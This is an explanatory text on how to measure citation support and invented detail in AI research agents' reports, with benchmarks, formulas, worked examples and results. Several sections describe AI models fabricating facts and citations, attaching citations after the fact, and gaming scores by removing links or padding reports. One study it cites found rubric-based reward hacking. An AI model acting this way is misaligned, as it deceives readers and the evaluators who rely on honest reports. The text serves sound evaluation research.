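A link can fail because the page has moved, a paywall or bot detector blocks the checker, or the connection times out, or because the model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) therefore separates whether a cited page exists from whether it supports the claim. Comparing the cited address with those in the trace can often settle whether the page exists.

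The failure rate also depends on the tool that fetches the pages. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, at most 6% of links failed to open for 12 of the 14 models. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, used a different tool to read the sources of nine search and research systems, and that tool failed on roughly 15% of the addresses. The systems and dates also differed, so the tool may explain only part of the gap. A checker should still try a second tool before calling a link dead.

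Narayanan Venkit and colleagues exclude unreadable pages from the measures that depend on page content. This avoids penalising an agent for citing a journal behind a paywall, but it also lets an agent escape a penalty by citing pages that nobody can open. Counting every unreadable page as a failure would prevent that, but it would penalise agents for citing paywalled journals. The fairest solution is to check each claim against the copy of the page saved in the trace, if there is one, and otherwise to report the claim separately as unresolved.

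### Counting supported citations

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks, scores citations with a method called FACT, which has two measures. Yu and colleagues still used both in October 2026.

FACT first uses a language model to extract pairs of statements and web addresses from a report. If several statements with the same address give the same fact, the model keeps only one, so an agent can't improve its score by repeating itself. The method then fetches each page, and a model decides whether the page supports the statement. In a test on 100 pairs, the model's verdicts matched 96% of people's "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts.

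Let *T* be the number of tasks, *N*ₜ the number of distinct pairs in the report for task *t*, and *S*ₜ the number of those pairs in which the page supports the statement. The two measures are:

citation accuracy = (1/*T*) × Σ (*S*ₜ / *N*ₜ)

effective citations = (1/*T*) × Σ *S*ₜ

A report with no citations gets an accuracy of zero. Accuracy is averaged over tasks, so short and long reports have equal weight. For example, if pages support 90 of the 100 pairs in one report and one of the two pairs in another, accuracy is 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. Pooling the pairs would give 91/102, or 89%.

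The second measure counts the supported facts an agent finds but does not subtract unsupported ones. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini agent averaged 111.21 effective citations per report with an accuracy of 81.44%, while Grok's agent averaged 8.15 with an accuracy of 83.59%. If each agent's accuracy was roughly the same in every report, readers had to catch about 25 citations that did not support their statements in a Gemini report, and fewer than two in a Grok report.

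The four research agents that Du and colleagues tested had citation accuracies of 78% to 90%, well above most of the scores in Onweller and colleagues' study of newer models. Models probably did not become that much worse at citing within a year. The two studies pair claims with links differently and use different judges, so their scores are not comparable.

Neither of FACT's measures covers claims without citations. An agent could add ten invented prices without sources and keep the same scores. It could also raise its accuracy score by removing the links from its most doubtful claims.

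### A table of every claim and every source

*DeepTRACE* uses two grids, or matrices, with a row for each claim and a column for each source that the report lists. In the citation matrix *C*, the entry *C*ᵢⱼ is 1 if claim *i* cites source *j*, and 0 otherwise. In the factual-support matrix *S*, the entry *S*ᵢⱼ is 1 if source *j* supports claim *i*, whether or not the claim cites it. The main measures are:

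citation accuracy = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ / Σ *C*ᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ / Σ *S*ᵢⱼ

unsupported statements = relevant claims that no listed source supports / all relevant claims

Relevant claims are those that help to answer the user's question. The sums run over every cell, so the top line of the first two formulas counts the citations that lead to a supporting source. This table combines both matrices for a short report on Harwick's library:

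| Claim | Council page | Newspaper article | Library website |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in June 2019. | Cited, supports | Supports | Supports |
| It cost £4 million. | Cited | Supports | |
| It holds 20,000 books. | | | Cited, supports |
| It has a café. | | Cited | |

Two of the four citations lead to a source that supports the claim, so citation accuracy is 50%. In five cells, the source supports the claim, and the report cites two of those, so thoroughness is 40%. No source supports the claim about the café, so one claim in four is unsupported. The citation for the price lowers citation accuracy, but the price does not count as unsupported because the newspaper gives it.

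The second matrix needs many more judgements than a check of citations alone. A report with 50 claims and 20 sources needs 1,000 judgements, while checking 40 individual citations needs only 40.

A report can also raise its thoroughness score by citing indiscriminately, since one that cited every source for every claim would score 100%. ARI, one of You.com's research modes, comes close to this pattern, with a thoroughness of 96.77% and a citation accuracy of 39.33%.

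Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to the public versions of the systems. These are their results for five research modes on August 27, 2025:

| Research mode | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| You.com | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
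| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

You.com had the second-highest citation accuracy in this group, but about three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in its sources. A score based only on citations would not have shown this. In the ordinary search modes, 23% to 47% of statements were unsupported, a smaller share than in most of the research modes, so longer reports with more sources were not generally better supported.

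However, the figures show signs of errors. For GPT-5's research mode and You.com's ARI, the shares of relevant statements and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, though nothing in the definitions suggests they should. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations per report. At 58% accuracy, three or four of those would be correct, which is hard to reconcile with almost no relevant statement having support.

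The judge also adds doubt, because its verdicts on 100 support decisions had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. The matrices define the measures clearly, but these percentages are not a sound basis for deciding which product to trust.

### Claims without a citation of their own

Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so a claim without one may still have a source. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, try to recover that source from the surrounding text. They divide claims into six types:

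- Type A claims have their own citation.
- Type B and C claims depend on a citation elsewhere in the report. In their example, type B takes it from the same paragraph and type C from an earlier one.
- Types D to F are structural statements, the report's own reasoning and other claims that the method treats as uncheckable, including those with no source it can recover.

For each sentence *s*ᵢ, a language model identifies the set *R*(*s*ᵢ) of earlier sentences that it depends on. If *C*(*s*) is the set of citations attached to a sentence, the sources to check are:

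*V*(*s*ᵢ) = *C*(*s*ᵢ) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*s*ₖ), for every *s*ₖ in *R*(*s*ᵢ)

A sentence keeps its own citations and inherits those of the sentences it builds on. In one example, a report cites a source for the claim that solar cells have reached efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. The next sentence attributes this to layering different semiconductor materials, and the next paragraph predicts that solar farms will need less land. Neither has a citation, so the method checks both against the source for the efficiency figure.

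An inherited citation counts as support only if the judge confirms that the page supports the claim. If the page contains the 45% figure but not the layers, the sentence about layers fails. The method is therefore better suited to finding embellishments than one that assumes a citation covers the whole paragraph.

Han and colleagues look for an uncited sentence's source only in earlier sentences, so they would overlook a source cited at the end of a paragraph. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation to the uncited sentences before it, which would leave the sentence about semiconductor layers unchecked. Both ways of placing citations are common. A checker could use both rules, as long as the judge still tested every pair of sentence and source.

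The last sentence of the solar example says that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The method finds no source for this claim and labels it type F. The judge verifies only types A to C, so it never checks the claim that most resembles an invented detail. A measure of unsupported detail should check such claims against the trace and count them as failures if nothing there supports them.

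Sorting checkable claims from uncheckable ones is also error-prone. The configuration Han and colleagues chose found about 91% of the claims that human annotators had listed, but its F1 score for sorting them, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was only 79%.

DEER also scores the reliability and variety of a report's sources, which most citation checks ignore. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026), no benchmark yet covers the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source. DEER measures much of this chain, but only for the claims it sends to the judge.

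### Widening the search from the cited page to the trace

To tell misattributions from fabrications, Zhan and colleagues check the claims in DeepHalluBench in two rounds.

In the first round, a program cuts the cited pages into blocks of 15 sentences and selects up to five that best match the claim. A small entailment model accepts the claim if it is more than 99% confident that a block supports it. Otherwise, a larger language model decides. In two tests, the small model settled about 40% of the claims, with no overall loss of accuracy.

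The second round rechecks the claims that failed the first. For a cited claim, the program searches every page the agent retrieved, and support there makes the claim a misattribution instead of a fabrication. With *M* misattributions and *F* fabrications among *N* claims, the rate of what Zhan and colleagues call grounding hallucination is:

*H* = (*F* + *M*) / *N*

Here *N* includes claims in the agent's intermediate summaries as well as the final report. If an intermediate claim has no citation, the first round already checks it against all the retrieved pages. If the claim fails, the second round compares it with earlier claims that passed, and the judge may accept it as a reasonable inference or common knowledge.

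On DeepHalluBench, Salesforce's agent had a higher combined rate of the two faults than OpenAI's (32.0% compared with 22.1%), but a smaller share of its claims were fabrications (10.6% compared with 14.6%). Most of its errors were misattributions, which better citation tracking could fix. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because Zhan and colleagues selected tasks that tended to cause hallucinations.

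Gaps in the trace, or a search that overlooks the right block, can make a supported claim look fabricated. Zhan and colleagues also tell the judge to accept ambiguous claims, which makes it more likely to miss real fabrications. These errors shift the measured fabrication rate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

The method also accepts a claim only if at least one document supports it by itself. FACT and Onweller and colleagues' method also judge one page at a time. This causes errors when a claim depends on several pages. Suppose one page lists 45,000 loans and 6,000 members for Harwick's library, and another lists 30,000 loans and 5,000 members for the library in Overby, also an invented town. A report citing both pages could correctly state that Harwick lends more books per member, 7.5 compared with 6. Neither page alone supports this comparison,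 so a judge that checked them separately would record two bad citations for a sound claim. The judge should see the relevant passages from all the cited pages together.

### One report with four scores

Suppose an agent writes a report with 50 checkable claims, of which 40 have one citation each. A checker with access to the trace reaches these verdicts:

| Result | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Cited, and the cited page supports the claim | 30 |
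| Cited, but only another retrieved page supports the claim | 4 |
| Cited, but no retrieved page supports the claim | 3 |
| Cited, but the link is dead and the trace has no copy | 3 |
| Uncited, but a retrieved page supports the claim | 6 |
| Uncited, and no retrieved page supports the claim | 4 |

For the three claims with dead links, no other retrieved page settles the matter. The share of supported claims then depends on which claims and pages the checker includes:

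| Claims counted | Evidence accepted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cited claims | The cited page | 30/40 | 75% |
| Cited claims with working links | The cited page | 30/37 | 81% |
| All claims | The claim's own citation | 30/50 | 60% |
| All claims | Any retrieved page | (30 + 4 + 6)/50 | 80% |

The lowest score, 60%, is the share of the report's claims that a reader can confirm by following the links. It is citation accuracy (75%) multiplied by the share of claims that have a citation (80%). The two highest scores, 81% and 80%, are close only by chance. The first leaves out 13 claims, while the second covers the whole report but counts support from pages that readers may never find.

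The share of fabricated claims is the most useful measure of unsupported detail. Of the 50 claims, seven (14%) have no support in the retrieved pages, three of them cited and four uncited. Another four (8%) are misattributed, and three (6%) are unresolved because their links are dead. If copies of the missing pages were found, the fabrication rate could stay at 14% or rise to as much as 20%.

The example also shows how easily an agent could game a score based on cited claims. If it removed the links from the ten cited claims that did not pass, all 30 remaining citations would be correct, and citation accuracy would rise from 75% to 100%. The report would contain the same fabrications, with fewer links to help the reader spot them, and the scores over all claims would not improve.

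DEER's method could recover some of the missing citations. If four of the six supported but uncited claims followed from sentences that cited the right page, 34 of the 50 claims (68%) would have support from their own citation or an inherited one. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state whether it includes inherited citations and how it treats dead links and uncited claims.

### Citations attached after the fact

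A page can support a claim even though the model wrote the claim from memory. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the page supports the statement. They call it faithful only if the page was also among the documents the model had and influenced what it wrote. They use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a page that agrees.

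Their example is the question of Germany's capital. A model may already know that the answer is Berlin and then cite a document that confirms it. The citation looks the same as one from a model that learned the answer from the document. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", in which case the citation is wrong as well. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for citations, so their citations cannot show where the answer came from.

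A correct citation is useful to a reader who only wants to confirm a fact, however the model chose it. The claim is also grounded by the usual test, since the agent had a page that supports it. But success on one subject may not carry over to others. A model that writes from memory and then looks for a link will often do well on Berlin, because its memory is right and many pages agree. On a little-known library, it is more likely to invent a price and link to a page that doesn't give it.

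A check for support cannot detect this, because a post-rationalised citation can pass it. Researchers instead change the documents and run the model again.

#### Planting a phrase

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere built to answer questions with citations. They gave it five passages with each question. They then took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another document and asked the question again. A phrase of a few words adds little information, so adding it should not make the model more likely to cite that document.

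The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those cases, Command R+ cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

The 57% figure is how often one model from 2024 cited a document after researchers had altered it. The paper's abstract presents it more broadly, as the share of citations that are unfaithful, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies it to current systems in general. The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but not how many ordinary citations a model attaches after the fact. A relevant document may also have supported the claim before the change.

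*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) makes the test stricter by requiring exactly one citation per sentence. The original page also stays in the context, so the model has to stop citing it in order to cite the altered page. A switch is therefore stronger evidence that the model chose the citation by matching words. It still does not prove that the answer came from memory, since a model could learn a fact from one page and then cite the wrong one.

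#### Changing the fact

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests for memory more directly. The researchers find a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and run the model again. For instance, they could change the Eiffel Tower's height from 330 metres to 350. A model that now answers 350 has used the passages, and one that still answers 330 has relied on memory. The researchers discard cases where the model gives both values or neither, and exclude values that appear in the question.

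This test may overstate how much a model relies on memory when the passages are accurate. A model that has memorised the tower's height may detect the error in the altered passage and reject it, which is often what a user would want. Its answer of 330 shows that it used memory instead of a false page, but it might have used the page if the two had agreed. Obscure facts reduce this problem because the model is less likely to have memorised a different value.

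#### Removing the page

*The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a score for how much a document *d* contributes to a claim *c*:

score(*d*, *c*) = Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed)

If the probability of the claim is 0.9 with the page and 0.2 without it, the score is 0.7, and the page had a large effect. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, the score is zero, so the model did not need the page to make the claim. The paper estimates the effect from the model's internal scores for the words of the claim, which may not be available for commercial agents. A researcher without those scores could run the model many times and count how often the claim appears.

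A score of zero does not always mean that the claim came from memory. If two pages give the price of a library and one is removed, the model can still use the other, even if it originally relied on the first. The test is more informative if researchers remove every page that contains the fact, as Fischer and colleagues did with scientific papers. If the model still makes the claim, it probably came from memory or inference.

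All these tests work best when the documents stay fixed apart from the planned change. An agent on the live web may search differently on a second run and find other pages, which would hide the effect of the change. Researchers can avoid this by saving the evidence from one run and repeating only the writing step. Outsiders usually can't do that with a commercial agent, so they can test whether a citation is correct more easily than whether the agent used the cited source.

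## Combining claim verdicts into a score for a system

Comparing research systems requires turning thousands of verdicts on single claims into a few numbers. The simplest is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, but an agent can raise its precision by writing less. A report containing only the supported claim "Harwick opened a new library in 2019" would have a precision of 100% but be almost useless.

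*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of training a small Llama model to be more factual. On biographies, the version trained with a method called FAITH had the highest precision, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the original model. But it wrote only about one sentence per person, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12 for the original model.

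### Rewarding supported claims as well as precision

Wei and colleagues, who built the SAFE checker in 2024, proposed a remedy called F1@K. It adds a simple measure of recall, which is how much of the desired content a report includes. The evaluator chooses *K*, the number of supported claims that a complete report should have. Song and colleagues use the same measure. For a report with *T* claims, of which the evidence supports *S*:

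precision *P* = *S* / *T*

recall *R* = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a report needs both to score well. A system's score is its average over all reports. These are the results for two reports when *K* is 64:

| | Short report | Long report |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 44 | 110 |
| Supported claims | 40 | 90 |
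| Unsupported claims | 4 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| F1@K | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The long report scores higher even though it has five times as many unsupported claims. That ranking is right for a reader who wants broad coverage and will check anything important before using it, but not for one who will rely on the report without checking or whose question needed only 40 facts.

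An agent can even raise its F1@K score by padding a report. Until a report has *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*), and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than *S*/(*T* + *K*). For the short report, that threshold is 40/108, or 37%. If the agent added 24 details and only half were supported, unsupported claims would increase from 4 to 16, but the score would still rise from 0.74 to 0.79. F1@K by itself is therefore a poor measure of unsupported detail.

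An evaluator who cares more about precision can give it more weight. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, use the general formula:

F*β* = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*)

Values of *β* below 1 give more weight to precision. With *β* = 0.5, the short report scores 0.83 and the long one 0.85. With *β* = 0.4, the short report scores higher, at 0.86 against 0.84.

The choice of *K* matters just as much. With the ordinary formula, the short report scores higher if *K* is 44 or less, and the long one does if *K* is 45 or more. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the responses they are comparing, so a report's score depends partly on how much other models write. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift the score of identical responses by more than 0.1.

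There is a more natural choice of *K* when the source is known. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets *K* to the number of claims in the source when the writer's task is to include all of them. If a splitter found ten claims in the note about Harwick's library, *K* would be 10, and the agent's expansion, in which six of the ten claims are supported, would score 0.60.

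*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) calls a fixed target "inherently brittle" for open questions. Its method instead extracts a list of facts from retrieved documents, and a model rates each fact's relevance to the question and importance to the topic. These ratings determine each fact's weight, and recall is the share of the total weight that the report covers. A report gets more credit for the library's opening date than for its café, but the result depends on which documents the search returns.

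F1@K also gives credit for any supported claim, even if it doesn't help answer the question. *FactReasoner* (2025) notes that the formula assumes claims do not overlap, so an agent could raise its score by repeating itself. When Amatya and colleagues used a filter to stop counting irrelevant claims as supported, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on a more varied set of questions. The true effect is probably smaller, because human reviewers agreed with only 55% of the filter's decisions to remove a claim.

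### Errors per claim and errors per report

An error rate per claim shows how reliable a system's statements are, while an error rate per report shows how often a reader will receive a report with at least one error. A low rate per claim can produce a high rate per report. If each claim has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a report with 60 claims contains an error is:

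1 − (1 − 0.005)⁶⁰ ≈ 26%

Errors are often not independent, since one bad source or a difficult topic can cause several. Suppose 100 such reports contain 6,000 claims and 30 errors. If the errors are independent, about 26 reports will have at least one. If they always come in threes, only ten will, and if all 30 are in the same report, only one will. The rate per claim is 0.5% in every case.

*AgenticFinBench* reports both rates for its 18 configurations. Hallucinated claims, meaning ungrounded claims that outside evidence refutes, made up 0.03% to 2.38% of all claims, but 0.9% to 47.0% of responses contained at least one. The table compares the observed share of such responses with the share expected if errors were independent and each response had the system's average number of claims.

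| System | Claims per response | Hallucinated claims | Affected responses if errors were independent | Affected responses observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on Codex CLI | 32.1 | 0.03% | 1% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi | 126.8 | 0.62% | 55% | 41.7% |
| DuMate | 38.7 | 2.38% | 61% | 41.7% |
| Seed-2.1-pro on Trae Work | 49.0 | 2.13% | 65% | 47.0% |

The last three systems had fewer affected responses than independent errors would produce, which suggests that their errors clustered. Differences in response length could explain part of the gap. The researchers also had only partial traces for DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro, so some errors they counted as hallucinations may have come from sources.

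DeepSeek and DuMate had the same share of affected responses, although DuMate's error rate per claim was almost four times as high. DeepSeek's responses had more than three times as many claims. Length has a similar effect within a single system. When the researchers sorted Kimi K3's responses into four groups by number of claims, the share with a refuted or unverified claim rose from 43% in the shortest group to 81% in the longest. The rate per claim stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

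A developer who wants to know whether a change made the writing more reliable should therefore use the rate per claim. A client who will act on a whole report needs the rate per report, preferably for reports of similar length.

### Severity and errors with a common cause

Both rates treat a wrong opening month as equal to an error that reverses a report's main conclusion. *AgenticFinBench* instead scores each response out of 100 and deducts points for factual errors according to their effect:

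- A minor error, which doesn't weaken the answer to the user's question, costs 3 points.
- A major error, which weakens an important fact, explanation or comparison, costs 12 points.
- A critical error, which reverses the main conclusion or breaks a key calculation, costs 25 points and limits the total score to 60.

The benchmark also charges only once for errors with the same cause. Suppose an agent invents a price of £4 million for Harwick's library, divides it by the town's population and concludes that Harwick spent more per head than Overby. If all three claims are false, a count of claims records three errors, although a single correction would fix them. *AgenticFinBench* takes the largest penalty in such a group and subtracts any points that the same error has already cost the response. The final score is:

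*Q* = the smaller of *M* and max(0, *W* − *D*)

Here *W* is the points earned for good content, *D* is the sum of the penalties, and *M* is the lowest limit that applies, or 100 if there is none. For example, DuMate attributed an investment fund's fee to active stock selection, but the fund tracks an index. This major error lowered DuMate's score from 92.50 to 80.50.

For example, Kimi K3 had 89.89 points on a question about gold funds, but it recommended specific percentages to invest in each fund, a mistake that carried a 25-point penalty and limited the score to 60. It had already lost 3.75 points for the same advice, so only the remaining 21.25 were deducted. That left 68.64, which the limit reduced to 60.

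Severity weights require a person or a model to judge how much each error matters and which errors share a cause. An evaluator who uses them should also publish the unweighted counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

### How rubrics miss or reward invented detail

Many benchmarks score reports with a rubric instead of checking each claim. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, provide 101 research tasks with 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and negative weights penalise faults such as factual errors and irrelevant material. A judge decides whether a report meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0:

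score = Σ (weight × judgement) / Σ (positive weights)

In one example, the task is to assess whether social media has done more harm than good. A report earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for mentioning regulation, and loses 4 for making blanket statements without citations. A report that covers five areas, doesn't mention regulation and gets half the penalty for partly committing the fault scores 5 − 2 = 3 points out of 8, or 38%.

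Sharma and colleagues also tested a simpler version in which partly meeting a criterion counts as not meeting it. This removes partial credit for good qualities and partial penalties for faults, so the same report would lose nothing for its unsourced statements and score 5/8, or 63%. However, judges agreed with people more often when they had only two options, with agreement scores of 0.72 to 0.76 compared with 0.53 to 0.57.

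With partial credit, Google's Gemini agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6% in tests of their 2025 versions. These scores combine completeness, reasoning, style and sourcing, so a reader can't tell from them how much of a report was unsupported.

A rubric can also give points for invented details, even if it penalizes missing citations. Suppose a rubric for a report on Harwick's library gives 5 points for the cost and 3 for the architect, and deducts 4 for figures without citations. An agent that invents both details and cites the council's home page for them scores 100% if the judge does not open the link. If the agent also invented a café, its score would not change, because no criterion mentions one.

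Ryu and colleagues explain the problem by comparing rubric coverage to recall, because a judge mainly checks whether the desired content is present. False or unnecessary content does not lower the score unless a criterion covers it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on a rubric learned to satisfy it under a strong grader. Other judges then rated its answers 1.07 points higher for completeness than before training, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The strong grader did not prevent these declines, because the fault was in the rubric.

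More specific rubric criteria help detect false facts. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, copied 750 reports and falsified three to five facts in each copy. When a model wrote the rubric from the user's question and search results, the original failed to outscore the false copy in 13.2% of cases, compared with 6.1% when the rubric came from a structured set of evidence collected before the question was written. The test altered existing facts, so it does not show how well either kind of rubric detects added details.

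Asking a model which report is better, without a rubric, can also produce errors. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 comparisons that at least two of three models got wrong. In about four, the judge overlooked missing or fictional references, often because precise numbers made the report look convincing. In about four others, it mistook true facts for fabrications.

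### Adding a claim check to a rubric

*AgenticFinBench* shows how much a claim check can change a ranking based on rubrics. Each rubric gives 30 of its 100 points for evidence and accuracy, but a model writes it from the question alone, so it cannot cover every false statement a response might make. The researchers therefore calculated one score from the rubric alone and another that also included penalties from their claim audit.

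DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi ranked first when scored on the rubric alone. The audit lowered its score by 7.58 points, from 95.42 to 87.84, and moved it to fourth place. GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first with 89.20. The two systems' 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the new order at the top is uncertain, but DeepSeek clearly had its large lead only because the rubric score left out its errors.

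To find out which score better reflected expert opinion, the researchers asked financial experts to compare pairs of answers without knowing which systems wrote them or what scores the answers had received. Two experts judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows how often each scoring method agreed with the experts' verdict on random pairs and on pairs that the rubric score and the final score ranked in opposite orders.

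| Scoring method | Random pairs | Pairs ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 67.8% | 19.9% |
| Rubric, minus 8 points per hallucinated claim | 71.3% | 54.7% |
| Rubric with penalties for severity and common causes | 73.3% | 66.1% |

On random pairs, the final score agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other (71%). When the rankings with and without the audit conflicted, the experts usually preferred the one with it. Graded penalties also did better than a fixed deduction for each hallucinated claim, which suggests that judging severity is worth the extra work.

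Only claims that outside evidence refutes lead to audit penalties, so even the final score does not measure unsupported detail. GPT-5.6 Sol came first although 17.20% of its claims were true but ungrounded and another 2.41% were unverified.

### What to publish beside a score

A single score can hide many of these choices, so an evaluator should publish the following with it:

- **The number of claims and the length of the reports.** Without these, readers can't tell whether high precision came from careful writing or from saying little, or whether a high error rate per report came from length.
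- **The evidence set.** When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length, and their ranking changed.
- **The share of unresolved claims.** Seed-2.1-pro's hallucination rate was 2.13%, but its unconfirmed rate, which includes unverified claims, was 28.13%.
- **Refusals and empty answers, and how the score treats them.** On one set of questions, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when Amatya and colleagues left them out.
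- **A confidence interval that allows for clustered errors.** *AgenticFinBench* draws a new sample of questions from the original set thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. For Seed-2.1-pro's hallucination rate, this gives a 95% interval of 1.63% to 2.64%. Treating all 11,276 claims as independent would give about 1.86% to 2.40%, which is only about half as wide and would make the result look more certain than it is.

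## Testing whether the checker is right

A confidence interval calculated across questions shows how much a score depends on the choice of questions, but it does not account for the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one in twenty supported claims, adding more questions will not lower that error rate. To measure how often the judge is wrong, an evaluator has to compare its verdicts with labels from careful people, who also make mistakes.

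### Labelling a sample by hand

A validation has four steps:

1. The evaluator draws claims at random from each of the judge's verdicts, including the claims it passed. Checking only flagged claims would reveal false alarms but no misses.
2. Two people label each claim separately, using the same evidence and rules as the judge. They do not see its verdict, which might influence them.
3. A third person settles disagreements. The evaluator keeps the original labels as a record of how often two people agree.
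4. The evaluator compares the judge's verdicts with the final labels.

The simplest comparison is the share of claims on which judge and people agree. Like ordinary accuracy, it flatters a judge that accepts everything when unsupported claims are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so a judge that accepts everything scores 0.

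Sensitivity and specificity show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, which kappa does not show. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes.

A sample drawn by verdict needs weighting before it can give either figure. Suppose a judge flags 1,200 of 10,000 claims, and people label 200 flagged claims and 200 passed ones. They find that 124 of the flagged claims and three of the passed ones are unsupported. Without weights, sensitivity would seem to be 124/127, or 98%, and specificity 197/273, or 72%. But each flagged claim in the sample stands for six claims and each passed one for 44:

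| | Flagged | Passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 124 × 6 = 744 | 3 × 44 = 132 | Sensitivity 744/876 = 85% |
| Supported | 76 × 6 = 456 | 197 × 44 = 8,668 | Specificity 8,668/9,124 = 95% |

The sensitivity figure depends heavily on the three missed claims. If people had found four, it would have been 81%.

*AgenticFinBench* tested its auditor model against the judgments of three senior financial experts. Two of them labelled each of 2,126 claims as grounded or ungrounded, and the third settled disagreements. The auditor matched the final labels on 92.33% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.81. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement. The auditor also judged whether ungrounded claims were true, and matched the experts on 91.62% of 1,372 claims, with a kappa of 0.82.

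The researchers describe the auditor's agreement with the final labels as comparable to the agreement between experts, who matched each other on 93.13% of the grounding labels. This comparison makes the auditor look closer to the experts than it was. When two experts disagree about a yes-or-no label, the third has to side with one of them, so the average expert must have matched the final label on about 96.6% of claims. The auditor therefore differed from the final label about twice as often as an expert did, although the experts had the advantage of helping to decide it.

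The published agreement figure also does not separate the auditor's 163 errors into false alarms and missed unsupported claims. This matters most for systems with low rates of unsupported claims. The auditor found no support in the trace for 3.46% of the claims by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi, and a few false alarms per hundred claims could account for all of these.

### When the experts are wrong

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists could check research reports. PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health each wrote questions on a subject they had published on. Research agents from OpenAI and Google, along with an open-source agent, wrote the reports. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

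Among the 621 claims in the test set, the researchers hid 143 with known answers. They had altered 120 of these to introduce an error, such as a misattributed source, a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. The other 23 were narrow claims that their citations supported. The students knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

Working unaided, the students correctly judged 87 of the 143 known-answer claims (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims contained planted errors, so the students' main failing was accepting those errors. They caught between 64 and 87 of them, a sensitivity of 53% to 73%, depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they judged correctly.

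The students had to judge claims against the whole research literature, which is much harder than comparing a text with a known source, and a difficult claim could take hours. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well people would check the Harwick text against a 60-word note, but it does show that a specialist's label on a research report is not a reliable standard by itself.

#### Revising labels through audits

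Huang and colleagues propose a procedure called audit-then-score, in which labels stay open to revision:

1. A model, called the challenger, judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its evidence.
3. An auditor, either an expert or a trusted model, compares that evidence with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
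4. The researchers score the challenger against the revised labels.

They ran three rounds with the students as auditors and a stronger challenger each time. DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own checker.

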